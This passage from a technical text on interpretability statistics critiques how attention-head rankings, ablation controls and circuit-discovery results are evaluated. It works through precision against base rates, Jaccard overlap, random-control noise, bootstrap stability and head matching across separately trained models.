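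A researcher can also test a ranking without labels by removing components in order. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, did this with OPT-66B, a language model with 4,608 attention heads. They used gradients to estimate how much each head mattered for a task, then removed heads from the bottom of that ranking, 10% at a time. Average accuracy over 14 tasks changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. This supports the bottom of the ranking but doesn't show whether the top is in the right order. The natural comparison is a curve for heads removed at random, since a model may have many heads it doesn't need.

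### The Jaccard index and what its seeds vary

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two selected sets, such as the heads that one method picks in two runs:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for no shared members to 1 for identical sets. Its chance level depends on the share of components each set contains. Two random sets of 30 heads from 144 have $30 \times 30/144 = 6.25$ heads in common on average and 53.75 in their union, which gives an index of about 0.12. The number of shared heads typically varies by about two either way, so an overlap of eight or nine would be unremarkable. If each set holds a fraction $f$ of all components, the chance level is roughly $f/(2-f)$, or 0.18 for sets that hold 30% of the heads and 0.33 for sets that hold half of them. Bansal and colleagues report substantial overlap between the heads that matter for different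 tasks in OPT-66B, but judging how substantial it is requires knowing how many heads each set contains.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, list enough head sets to work through an example. Their prompts to Pythia 410M contain 200 symbols, each a B or a C. They measured how the model's preference between two answer words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. They then searched for a small set of heads that accounts for this change, judged by ablation and by patching. In one version of the test the symbols come in random order. The first run selected eight heads, and the second selected seven:

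| | Heads |
|---|---|
| In both runs | 10.2, 14.7, 15.10, 17.3, 19.6, 19.14 |
| Only in the first | 16.1, 16.14 |
| Only in the second | 12.14 |

The first two runs share six of the nine heads that either selected, so their Jaccard index is 6/9, or 0.67. A third run selected six heads, all of them in the second run's set. Its index is 6/7 with the second run and 5/9 with the first. Differences in set size limit these values, since a set of six and a set of seven can't have an index above 6/7.

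Random sets of eight and seven heads from all 384 would have an index of about 0.01. That baseline is too easy to beat, because the search first narrows the heads to 48 candidates. If both runs drew at random from the same 48, they would share 1.2 heads on average, for an index of about 0.08. The observed overlap is far above both values.

The seeds in this experiment are sampling seeds, which only change the order of the symbols in the prompts. The index of 0.67 therefore isn't evidence of what would happen in a second model. In three other versions of the test, the symbol order is fixed, and all five runs selected identical sets. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the selection is stable across new prompts, because the runs used the same inputs.

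Xu reports another index of exactly 1, comparing a 124-million-parameter model before and after further training on a second collection of English web text. The same five heads had an induction selectivity above 50× both times. This result is more informative than repeating a fixed calculation, because the weights changed. But the further training started from the finished weights and lasted only about 0.5 billion tokens, so it isn't comparable to training from scratch.

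Sets with little or no overlap can still have similar effects. When all the Bs come first, Li and colleagues' search selects only head 10.2. When all the Cs come first, it selects twelve heads, and 10.2 is not among them, so the Jaccard index is 0. Yet patching those twelve heads on the B-first prompts reproduces the change in preference almost completely, with a score of 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for head 10.2. Patching 10.2 on the C-first prompts scores only 0.13, though this compares one head with twelve.

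Replacing the two answer words gave a similar result. With the letters A and B as answers, a new search found sets that overlapped with the original ones at an average index of 0.39. Ablating the original sets still removed 70% of the effect, compared with 86% for the new sets. With "cat" and "dog", the index fell to 0.24, and the original sets removed 38%, compared with 64% for the new ones. Overlap and effect fell together, but a researcher who saw only the index of 0.39 would probably underestimate how well the old heads still worked.

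Head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained models, so a measure of agreement that matches heads by layer and head number can be near chance even if both models contain heads with the same roles.

| Measure | Question | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | How many of the top k are correct? | the base rate |
| Recall at k | How many of the correct ones are in the top k? | k divided by the number of components |
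| Average precision | Do the correct ones come early? | about the base rate |
| AUROC | How often does a correct one rank above an incorrect one? | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | Do two scores order all components alike? | 0 |
| Jaccard index | How much do two selected sets overlap? | about f/(2 − f) for sets holding a fraction f |

### Xu's precision table

Xu's main evidence that the spectral score works on several models is a table of precision at $k$ for three of them. A head counts as correct if its attention fits any of the six patterns with a selectivity of at least 30×.

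| Model | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 30 | k = 50 | k = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | – | – |
| Pythia 160M | 100% | 100% | 93% | 93% | – | – |
| Pythia 410M | 100% | 100% | 93% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Xu concludes that precision matches within 1 to 3 percentage points over an eightfold range of model size, but the models in the table span only a 3.3-fold range, from 124 to 410 million parameters. An eightfold range would fit if Xu's 51-million-parameter model were included, but it isn't in the table. At $k = 15$ the precision differs by 7 points, which is a difference of only one head.

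A more serious problem is that $k = 30$ covers 21% of the heads in each of the two smaller models but 8% in Pythia 410M. High precision is easier to maintain over the top 8% than over the top 21%. In Pythia 410M, $k = 80$ covers 21% of the heads, and at these matched fractions precision falls from 93% to 81%.

### What a random ranking would score

Xu counts at least 70% of Pythia 410M's heads as first-token heads, one of the six accepted patterns, so even a random ranking of the model's heads would have a precision of about 70%.

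The true base rate must be higher than 70%, which is 269 of the 384 heads, because heads with other patterns count too. Among the 80 top-ranked heads, Xu lists 44 more whose strongest pattern is previous-token, self or induction. If both counts use the same labels, at least 313 of the 384 heads are correct, or 82%. Xu's precision at 80 is 81%, so at that depth the ranking does no better than drawing heads at random.

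The figures for smaller $k$ are also less impressive given the base rate of 82%. In a random ranking, the top five heads would all be correct 36% of the time, and the top ten would all be correct 13% of the time. A random ranking would match or beat the 90% precision at $k = 30$ roughly one time in six.

The spectral score is still informative. Its 30 top-ranked heads from Pythia 410M include three first-token heads, whereas a random set of 30 would include about 21. This is expected, because a head that always attends to the opening token writes nearly the same thing for every prompt, so its output spans few directions and the score ranks it low. But the score then disagrees with the labels, which count these attention sinks as "correct" heads that should be at the top of the list.

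Dropping the first-token class from the labels gives a fairer test, under which 24 of the top 30 heads (80%) are correct. If at least 70% of all heads are first-token heads, at most 30% can be correct under the stricter labels, so the ranking performs far better than chance. This result is stronger than the one Xu reports, even though the precision is lower.

For the 124-million-parameter model, the base rate is harder to estimate. About 20% of its 144 heads, or 29, are first-token heads, and none of them is in the top 30. Adding the 28 correct heads in the top 30 gives a base rate of at least 57 of 144, or 40%. A precision of 93% is strong if the base rate is close to 40%, but weak if most of the 85 heads that are neither first-token heads nor in the top 30 also fit some pattern.

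The labels themselves are somewhat noisy. Xu repeated the labelling of the 124-million-parameter model's top heads at five positions in the text. Eleven of 14 self heads kept their label at all five, as did seven of nine previous-token heads. Most changes were between these two classes. Both classes count as correct, so these changes affect precision less than they affect claims about a particular role.

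### High precision with low recall

A researcher who wants to find induction heads needs to know recall, the share of those heads that the ranking places in the top k. Three of Pythia 410M's 11 induction heads are in the top 30, so recall at 30 is 27%. A random set of 30 heads would contain 0.86 induction heads on average, for a recall of 8%. The ranking does better than the random average, but about one random set in twenty would contain three or more.

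Recall of induction heads was apparently much higher in the 124-million-parameter model. Five of its top 30 heads are induction heads. Xu gives the number in the whole model as six in one passage and five in another, both for a cut-off of 50×. If the five in the top 30 are among them, recall is at least 83%. From this model to the other, precision at 30 falls from 28/30 to 27/30, while recall of induction heads falls by more than half.

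One reason is that heads in the larger model often have several roles. Induction is the strongest pattern in only one of its top 30 heads, but three of them pass the cut-off for induction. The ranking misses eight others, including head 8.6, which has the highest induction selectivity in the model, at 203×. Xu acknowledges that examining the top of the spectral ranking cannot replace checking every head for the role in question.

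### The "conserved" fraction of specialised heads

Xu also uses these counts to argue that models of different sizes devote the same share of their heads, 17–19%, to identifiable specialised work. The share is the number of correct heads in the top $k$ divided by the number of all heads, which can be written as

$$\frac{\text{correct in top } k}{N} = \text{precision at } k \times \frac{k}{N}$$

Xu used $k = 30$ for the two models with 144 heads and $k = 80$ for Pythia 410M, which has 384, so $k/N$ is 20.8% for all three. The share therefore can't exceed 20.8%, and it falls between 17% and 19.4% when precision is between 82% and 93%. For Pythia 410M, the share would be 7% with $k = 30$ and 12% with $k = 50$.

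Heads below the cut-off can also fit a pattern, and the calculation leaves them out. At least 40% of all heads in the 124-million-parameter model and 82% in Pythia 410M do so by Xu's own labels. One might reply that attention sinks shouldn't count as specialised. But without them the shares are no longer constant:

| Model | k / all heads | Correct in top k | Share of all heads | Share without first-token heads |
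|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 30 / 144 | 28 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 30 / 144 | 27 | 18.8% | about 15% |
| Pythia 410M | 80 / 384 | 65 | 16.9% | about 12% |

The count for Pythia 160M is uncertain. It is 27 here, but both the 93% in the precision table and Xu's breakdown by class correspond to 28.

Xu also reports where the spectral scores, sorted from high to low, bend, which doesn't depend on the choice of $k$. The bend comes after 30, 23 and 70 heads in the three models, or 21%, 16% and 18% of all heads. This suggests that a roughly similar share of heads has high scores in each model, although the bend doesn't involve the labels.

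In a separate count, Xu compared each head's selectivity for the induction target with the selectivity for randomly chosen positions. A head counted as selective if its value was above the 99th percentile of the random values. In Pythia 160M, 18.1% of heads passed this threshold, compared with 18.5% in Pythia 410M. Xu considers the match strong evidence that the share is a real property of these models.

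The similar totals are weak evidence that the two procedures agree, because they count different things. One counts heads in the top fifth of the spectral ranking that fit any of six patterns. The other counts heads anywhere in the model that attend more to the induction target than to a random position. The procedures could pick out largely different heads and reach similar totals by coincidence. The comparison also covers only two models.

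Xu also reports the second count for larger models. It is 25.8% for Pythia 1B, 4.7% for OLMo 1B and 27.3% for OLMoE, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Xu accepts that the share is not universal but describes it as constant within a model family. That holds for only two of the three Pythia sizes, because Pythia 1B differs from the other two.

### Choosing among ranking signals

Xu compared the spectral score, an integral over training, with eight other ways of turning the same measurements into a ranking on the 124-million-parameter model. Xu gives results for five of the nine methods.

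| Signal | Precision at 30 | Correct heads | Mean selectivity of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral over training | 0.97 | 29 | 5,791× |
| Spread (largest minus smallest) | 0.93 | 28 | 155× |
| Largest value | 0.93 | 28 | 177× |
| Mean after the ability emerges | 0.93 | 28 | 258× |
| Fastest rise | 0.53 | 16 | 169× |

The integral leads in precision by one head in 30, and even this is in doubt because Xu's precision table gives 93% (28 of 30 heads) for the same score, model and $k$. If that figure is right, the integral ties with three other signals. Picking the best of nine signals on a single model would also tend to overstate the winner's precision. Ranking by the fastest rise does clearly worse than the others, and with a base rate of at least 40% it may be little better than chance.

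The large difference in mean selectivity comes almost entirely from one previous-token head, 6.9, whose selectivity is 27,776×. It ranks fifth by the integral and fourteenth by the spread. The other four heads in the integral's top five average about 295×, close to the 258× in the row for the mean. Head 6.9 is in the top 30 by both measures, so it makes no difference to precision at that depth.

Xu's better argument for the integral is that it doesn't rank the first-layer heads of the Pythia models highest, as the spread does. Comparing precision on those models would test the choice between the two measures more directly than one head in 30 on GPT-2 124M does.

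## Ablation controls and sampling noise

A high score makes a component a candidate, but to claim that the model relies on it, a researcher has to show that removing it reduces performance more than removing randomly chosen components of the same kind. Chance affects this comparison because the result depends on which components are drawn as controls. Chance also affects which components score highly, because scores depend on the sample of prompts, even when the model is fixed.

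### From a ranking to a causal claim

Xu tests a set of heads in four steps. The first is to ablate the chosen heads as a group. The next is a matched-random control, which ablates equally many heads from the same layers and avoids the chosen ones. Ablating every head in those layers then gives an upper bound on the effect, and ablating the chosen heads one at a time shows how much each contributes. For the six top-ranked heads of the 124-million-parameter model, the group results were:

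| Heads ablated | Accuracy on induction prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| The six top-ranked heads | 0.85% |
| Matched random heads | 10.6% |
| All heads in the same layers | 0% |

Ablating the chosen heads lowered the model's performance by 15.3 percentage points, and ablating random heads lowered it by 5.5. Xu describes the first loss as about four times the second, but these figures give a ratio of 2.8.

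The upper bound shows how much of the available effect the chosen heads account for. In this case, 6 of the 36 heads in three layers produce nearly all of it. Removing a quarter of a model's heads would destroy many abilities, whichever heads those abilities depend on. This control therefore can't by itself rule out the possibility that the layers matter collectively and the chosen heads just happen to be in them, although Xu argues that it does. The matched-random control tests that possibility.

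In one of Xu's 51-million-parameter models, removing four heads together reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while the most damaging single removal left it at 60%. Single ablations understated the importance of these heads, but group ablations can also mislead. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), another preprint in the same series, describes "interferers", heads whose removal improves performance. Removing interferers together with helpful heads may have little effect, and only single ablations reveal that the individual effects offset each other.

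The code also has to zero a head's output before it passes through $W_O^h$, while the head still has its own block of numbers. Afterwards, every number mixes contributions from all the heads in the layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared ablations before and after this step for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task. The two sets of measured effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), so ablating after $W_O^h$ reveals practically nothing about a head.

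Xu's code ablates the heads in the right place. However, the first preprint sets the heads' outputs to zero, while the later one describes the same method as replacing them with their average over the batch. Effect sizes from the two preprints may therefore not be comparable.

It also helps to test heads on different prompts from those used to select them. Heads chosen for their large effects on one set of prompts will tend to have smaller effects on another, because luck contributed to the choice. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* therefore selects heads on some prompts and tests them against matched controls on others. Xu scores and ablates heads on the same batch of induction prompts. Because the scores are based on attention and the test on accuracy, this overlap is a less serious problem than choosing heads by their ablation effect, but it doesn't show how well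 the result holds for new prompts.

### What the control has to match

If random control heads are matched to a set only by number, the set can look harmless because of the layers it is in. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on completing patterns such as AAABAAA in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 heads that attend most strongly to the symbol that occurs only once lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. The random heads could come from any layer, so they may have included more heads from layers where removal is especially harmful.

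Another result in the same study supports this explanation. Pinier and colleagues took 130 of these "novelty" heads from roughly the same layers as 130 "repetition" heads, which attend to repeated symbols. Removing the novelty heads lowered performance by 15 points, while removing the repetition heads lowered it by 5.5. When they instead removed heads in order of score, without matching layers, performance fell more without the repetition heads. The two tests used different novelty heads, so layer may not explain the whole reversal, but the researchers recommend layer-matched controls.

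Heads in the same layer can still differ in ways that affect the result. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examined a head in layer 26 of Gemma 4 31B. Removing it did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similarly strong activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads whose output matrices had a similar norm (overall size). Much of the head's apparent importance may therefore have come from the size of its output matrix.

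### Why one random draw is not enough

In Pythia 1B, eleven heads have an induction selectivity of at least 10×, and ablating them reduces accuracy from 4.05% to zero. When Xu ablated a random set matched to these heads, accuracy rose to 36.05%. Xu then drew eight more control sets for this model and for two others:

| Model | No ablation | First draw | Mean of eight more | Standard deviation | Range of the eight |
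|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 points | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 points | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 points | 3.85–15.60% |

The later draws for Pythia 1B show that the result depends heavily on which heads the random-number generator picks. Someone who saw only the first draw might conclude that these layers contain heads that strongly suppress induction. Xu found that ablating only attention sinks didn't reproduce the rise, and neither did ablating only the heads that seemed likely to be responsible. Leaving those suspected heads out of the original random set didn't remove the rise either, and Xu found no consistent explanation.

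The low baseline makes this noise harder to interpret. The baseline accuracy of 4.05% is 81 correct answers on 2,000 prompts, so an ablation can lower accuracy by at most about 4 points but could raise it by up to 96. The standard deviation of the controls is about twice the largest possible fall. In OLMo 1B, the baseline is 20 correct answers, and ablating three induction heads reduces this to one.

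Ranks are more informative than averages here. Ablating the eleven chosen heads of Pythia 1B gave lower accuracy than any of the nine control draws. If the chosen heads were no different from random heads in the same layers, they would rank last among the ten sets one time in ten. With $m$ control draws, this test can't give a probability below $1/(m+1)$, so reaching 1 in 20 takes at least 19 draws. Xu recommends a minimum of five draws for large control effects, but five draws can't give a probability below 1 in 6.

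For small circuits, a researcher can sometimes test every possible control. Xu's stricter cut-off selects three heads in Pythia 1B, one in layer 4 and two in layer 7. Each layer has eight heads, so excluding the selected ones leaves seven choices in layer 4 and fifteen pairs in layer 7, or 105 control sets. Xu tested one of them, which gave 4.40%. A single draw gives no estimate of how much the effect varies between control sets, though Xu considers one draw adequate when its effect is small.

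Xu also reports ablations of previous-token heads, with control accuracies of 4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30% for the three models. The induction-head controls have the same three accuracies, although the previous-token sets contain eight or nine heads and the induction sets contain three or four. This suggests that Xu reused the induction-head controls, in which case they don't match the previous-token heads in number or layer.

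The later preprint contains another misleading draw. On the name task, Xu ablated five heads in OLMo 1B that attend to the repeated name, called S-Inhibition heads. Accuracy fell by 32 points, whereas ablating one set of random heads raised it by 5 points. Xu describes the difference as essentially infinite. Over ten draws, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, so the ratio of the two drops is 4.8. The table compares such ratios with the gap between chosen and random heads, measured in standard deviations of the ten draws. In the successor task, the model continues ordered lists, such as days of the week.

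| Model | Task and chosen heads | Chosen heads, points | Random heads, points | Xu's ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Names, S-Inhibition | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| OLMo 1B | Names, S-Inhibition | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Names, name-movers | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 1B | Names, name-movers | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
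| Pythia 1B | Successor, self heads | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 1B | Successor, self heads | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The ratio of 34 is by far the largest, but the underlying gap is smaller than the one for Pythia's S-Inhibition heads. The ratio is large because the random heads had almost no effect on average. That average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and if it had been −1.5 instead of −0.5, the ratio would have been 12. Reporting the separate draws, or at least their mean and spread, avoids this problem.

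### Controls in the first layers

The successor results also show why matched-random controls work poorly in the first two layers. The rest of the model depends on the early processing done by heads in these layers, so removing almost any group of them can damage many abilities at once. In OLMo 1B, removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5. Since accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, the ratio of the two drops couldn't have exceeded about 1.7 for any choice of heads.

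A low ratio in these layers is therefore weak evidence that the chosen heads have no special role. The control's effect also varies widely between draws. In Pythia 1B, the mean loss was 21.0 points with a standard deviation of 29.5, which implies that some draws did little harm and others did a lot.

It also helps to measure how much an ablation raises the model's loss on unrelated text. In the 51-million-parameter model mentioned above, all four chosen heads were in the first layer. Removing them raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 1.82, while removing the whole layer raised it to 3.96. Both ablations nearly eliminated the model's ability to recall the code word, but only the smaller one left its general ability largely intact.

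### Accuracy can hide a collapsing margin

Top-1 accuracy counts how often the correct token has the highest logit. An ablation can greatly reduce the correct token's lead over a competing token without changing which token comes first. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating five S-Inhibition heads changed accuracy on the name task by less than one point, but the correct name's average lead over the repeated name fell from 3.95 to 0.95 logits. For a prompt with those values, the correct name goes from 52 times as likely as the repeated name to 2.6 times as likely.

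The margin shows that these heads may matter a good deal for the task, although a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that they do nothing. The margin result needs a control too, because Xu's ten-draw comparison covers only accuracy. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average and may well have reduced the margin too.

Accuracy and margin can also diverge because accuracy depends on every token in the vocabulary. Before ablation, OLMoE ranked the correct name above the repeated one on 99.6% of prompts, but its top-1 accuracy was only 58.6% because function words or punctuation often scored higher than both names. An ablation that affects those other tokens can change accuracy without affecting the choice between names. Reporting both measures shows when this happens.

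### How much the choice of components varies

The controls above treat the chosen components as fixed, but repeating the selection with other prompts might yield different components from the same model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026, in the proceedings of ICML) examines this problem at three stages: the effect of an edge on one prompt pair, the approximation of that effect, and the selection of a circuit from the averaged scores.

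For the first stage, they calculated exact patching effects for every edge of GPT-2 small on the name task and on a task called greater-than, in which the model has to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They measured the variation between prompts with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. It was often around 0.5 for the exact effects and often exceeded 1 for edge attribution patching, the fast approximation.

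Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. With a coefficient of variation of 1 and 100 prompts, the average has a standard error of 10% of its value, which is precise enough to separate strong edges from weak ones. But if two edges near the cut-off have true averages that differ by 5%, one may be included in the circuit in one sample and the other in the next. When many edges have similar scores, small errors in the averages can therefore produce quite different circuits.

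Méloux and colleagues measured this with the bootstrap. They made 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement, and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. They did this for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. A third task, subject-verb agreement, required choosing between a singular and a plural verb. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. The error is the share of prompts on which a circuit's prediction differed from the full model's.

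| Task | Model | Bootstrap Jaccard | Bootstrap error | New datasets, Jaccard | Paraphrases, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names | Llama | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | – |
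| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | – |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 when they share 89% of their edges, while an index of 0.33 means they share about half. Only one of the eight combinations, GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, meets this standard.

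The bar is hard to apply to very small circuits. Across seven settings of the method, the name-task circuits of Llama Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges. If two circuits with six edges each share five of them, their index is 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the bar.

Méloux and colleagues also conclude that stability declines in larger models, but the effect of size is difficult to separate from that of circuit quality. On the name task, the bootstrap circuits for both Llama models disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts, compared with 11% for GPT-2 small. Circuits that disagree this often explain little of the behaviour, so their instability may not carry over to circuits that work well. The models also come from different families, which may contribute to the difference in stability.

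Newly generated datasets gave more stable circuits than the bootstrap did. For Llama on the name task, the error was 15% with new datasets and 66% with the bootstrap. This is surprising because averages over bootstrap samples should vary about as much as averages over fresh samples of the same size. The two procedures may therefore have differed in more than how they drew the prompts, for instance in the size or variety of the datasets.

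The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. For Llama Instruct on greater-than, one change of settings reduced a circuit's overlap with the most typical circuit to 0.086, although its error was nearly the same (20% instead of 19%). For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once and obtained 330 circuits for greater-than. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The circuits thus differ mostly in which edges they add to a small common core. The Jaccard index hides this core because it counts every edge equally.

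The study covers three simple tasks and one family of discovery methods. It does not vary the training seed, so all of this variation arises within fixed models.

### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Low overlap between circuits would matter less if they carried out the same computation. Two 2026 studies reached opposite conclusions about whether they do, partly because the studies varied different things.

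In the single-author preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same account of one model, using GPT-2 small and the name task. Before the main analysis, Mahale registered a grid of choices taken from published code, such as how to score edges, what to replace them with, and how large a circuit to keep. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit under the study's rules. The median Jaccard index between pairs of these circuits was 0.04.

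Differences in circuit size account for part of that figure. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a third had 5,000 or 10,000, so roughly a quarter of all pairs combine a 10-edge circuit with one of these large ones. The index for such a pair can't exceed 0.002.

Mahale also translated each circuit into a simple statement about where the behaviour takes place. Among circuits of the same size, two analysts would disagree 27% of the time about whether it was mainly in early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contained some information about location, but not enough for reliable agreement. Their functional agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

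The seed used to select the prompts made almost no difference to these statements. Holding this seed fixed lowered the overall rate of disagreement from 73.2% to 73.1%, while holding the measure used to evaluate circuits fixed lowered it to 59.4%. The seed's small effect is compatible with Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap results, because many edges can change while the broad description stays the same.

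*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the discovery method fixed and varied how common the prompt tokens were. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". The researchers divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands and added a control condition with tokens sampled at their natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

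The circuits differed between bands, and circuits for rare tokens were larger. But the edges found only for one band helped across all bands rather than mainly on that one, which suggests that the differences don't reflect separate mechanisms. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of different computations. Even within a single band, repeated runs produced different circuits that performed the same function.

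A test may find no difference because it cannot detect one. To check for this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules: copy from the prompt, or ignore it and give a memorized answer. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the same analysis found differences in both structure and function. In the main experiment, the transfer test could reliably detect advantages of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, so it might have missed smaller ones.

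The evaluation method can hide differences between circuits. Many studies keep all outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, including edges that the discovery method rejected. Two circuits with the same components but different edges are identical when evaluated this way. In the Pythia experiments, keeping all these edges raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 points compared with keeping only the selected ones.

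The two studies are compatible. One method applied to slightly different prompts may find interchangeable versions of a circuit, while methods with different objectives and size limits may find parts of the model that do different things. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing each circuit on the conditions that produced the others, but not from low overlap alone.

### Certifying that a choice is stable

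One remedy is to keep only the components that a method still selects when the prompts change. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, ICML 2026) turns this idea into a guarantee that works with any discovery method. The procedure deletes each example in the dataset with a fixed probability, runs the method on what remains, and repeats this many times. A component is in the circuit if the share of runs that selected it is above a threshold $\tau$, and out if the share that left it out is above $\tau$. Otherwise the procedure makes no decision.

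The guarantee rests on a simple observation. Suppose someone changes $r$ examples. The change can affect a run only if at least one of those examples survives deletion, and with deletion probability $p$, all of them disappear with probability $p^r$. The vote share can therefore move by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r)$ is at least one half, which gives

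$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With a threshold of 95% and a deletion probability of 90%, the choice is safe against any five changes to the dataset. With a deletion probability of 50%, the formula doesn't guarantee safety against even one change, so a useful guarantee requires deleting most of the data in each run. At 90%, a run on a dataset of 100 prompts would use only about ten. Because the vote shares are estimated from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

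Anani and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on image models, where certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of images. They also tested GPT-2 small on the name task, a harder version of it, and the greater-than task, where certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges with equal or better accuracy. The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, not other settings of the discovery method or a model trained from another seed. If the method makes the same mistake on every subset, the procedure will certify that mistake.

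### Measuring noise before comparing seeds

Two models trained from different seeds will nearly always give somewhat different results, and a researcher could easily misread the difference. The Pythia 1B controls gave values of 0.65% and 28.30% on the same model. If those values had come from two such models, the training seed would have seemed to matter a great deal.

Repeating the measurement within each model makes it possible to separate the two sources. If a researcher averages $m$ independent draws of prompts or control heads per model, the variance of the results across models is approximately

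$$s^2_{\text{observed}} \approx s^2_{\text{training seed}} + \frac{s^2_{\text{within}}}{m}$$

Suppose results from several training seeds, with one control draw each, have a standard deviation of 9 points. If the standard deviation across control draws within a model is 8.2 points, as in Pythia 1B, sampling noise accounts for 67 of the 81 units of variance. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.7 points between training seeds. Averaging ten draws per model would reduce the standard deviation of the sampling noise to 2.6 points, making the differences between seeds much easier to measure.

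The circuits found in repeated analyses of Llama-3.2-1B on the name task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39 with each other. Even if a researcher could match every edge between two copies of this model trained from different seeds, an index near 0.39 between their circuits would be no evidence that the seed had changed the circuit.

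## Matching components between separately trained copies of a model

Attention head numbers are arbitrary, so a researcher comparing two separately trained copies of a model component by component must first find which components correspond. The matching method affects how similar the two copies appear.

### Permutation symmetry

Reordering the attention heads in a layer doesn't change the model's output, a property called permutation symmetry. The same is true of the neurons in an MLP, as long as each neuron's input and output weights move with it. A layer with 12 heads has about 479 million equivalent orders.

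*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a useful check on any comparison method, which is to compare a trained sparse autoencoder with a copy whose features have been shuffled. The copy contains exactly the same features, so a sound method should report a perfect match, even though comparing the weights position by position would suggest that the two have little in common.

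Researchers can match heads across models by identifying them by role in each model separately, for instance with a prefix-matching test. The methods below instead match heads by similarity, so researchers don't have to specify a role in advance.

### Best match and one-to-one assignment

Best-match search takes each component of one model and picks the most similar component of the other. One-to-one assignment gives every component a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds that pairing efficiently. Suppose two models have three heads each, with these similarities:

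| | Head b1 | Head b2 | Head b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head a1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Head a2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Head a3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Best-match search from model A pairs both a1 and a2 with b1, and a3 with b3. The average similarity is 0.90, but this leaves out b2, which has no close counterpart in A. Searching from model B gives an average of only 0.77, because b2's best match, a2, has a similarity of 0.50.

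One-to-one assignment pairs a1 with b1, a2 with b2 and a3 with b3, and also gives 0.77. This shows that the two sets of heads differ, but it makes a2 look unstable even though model B contains a head that closely resembles it. The method gives every component a partner, even those with no real counterpart, so the list of pairs means little without the similarities.

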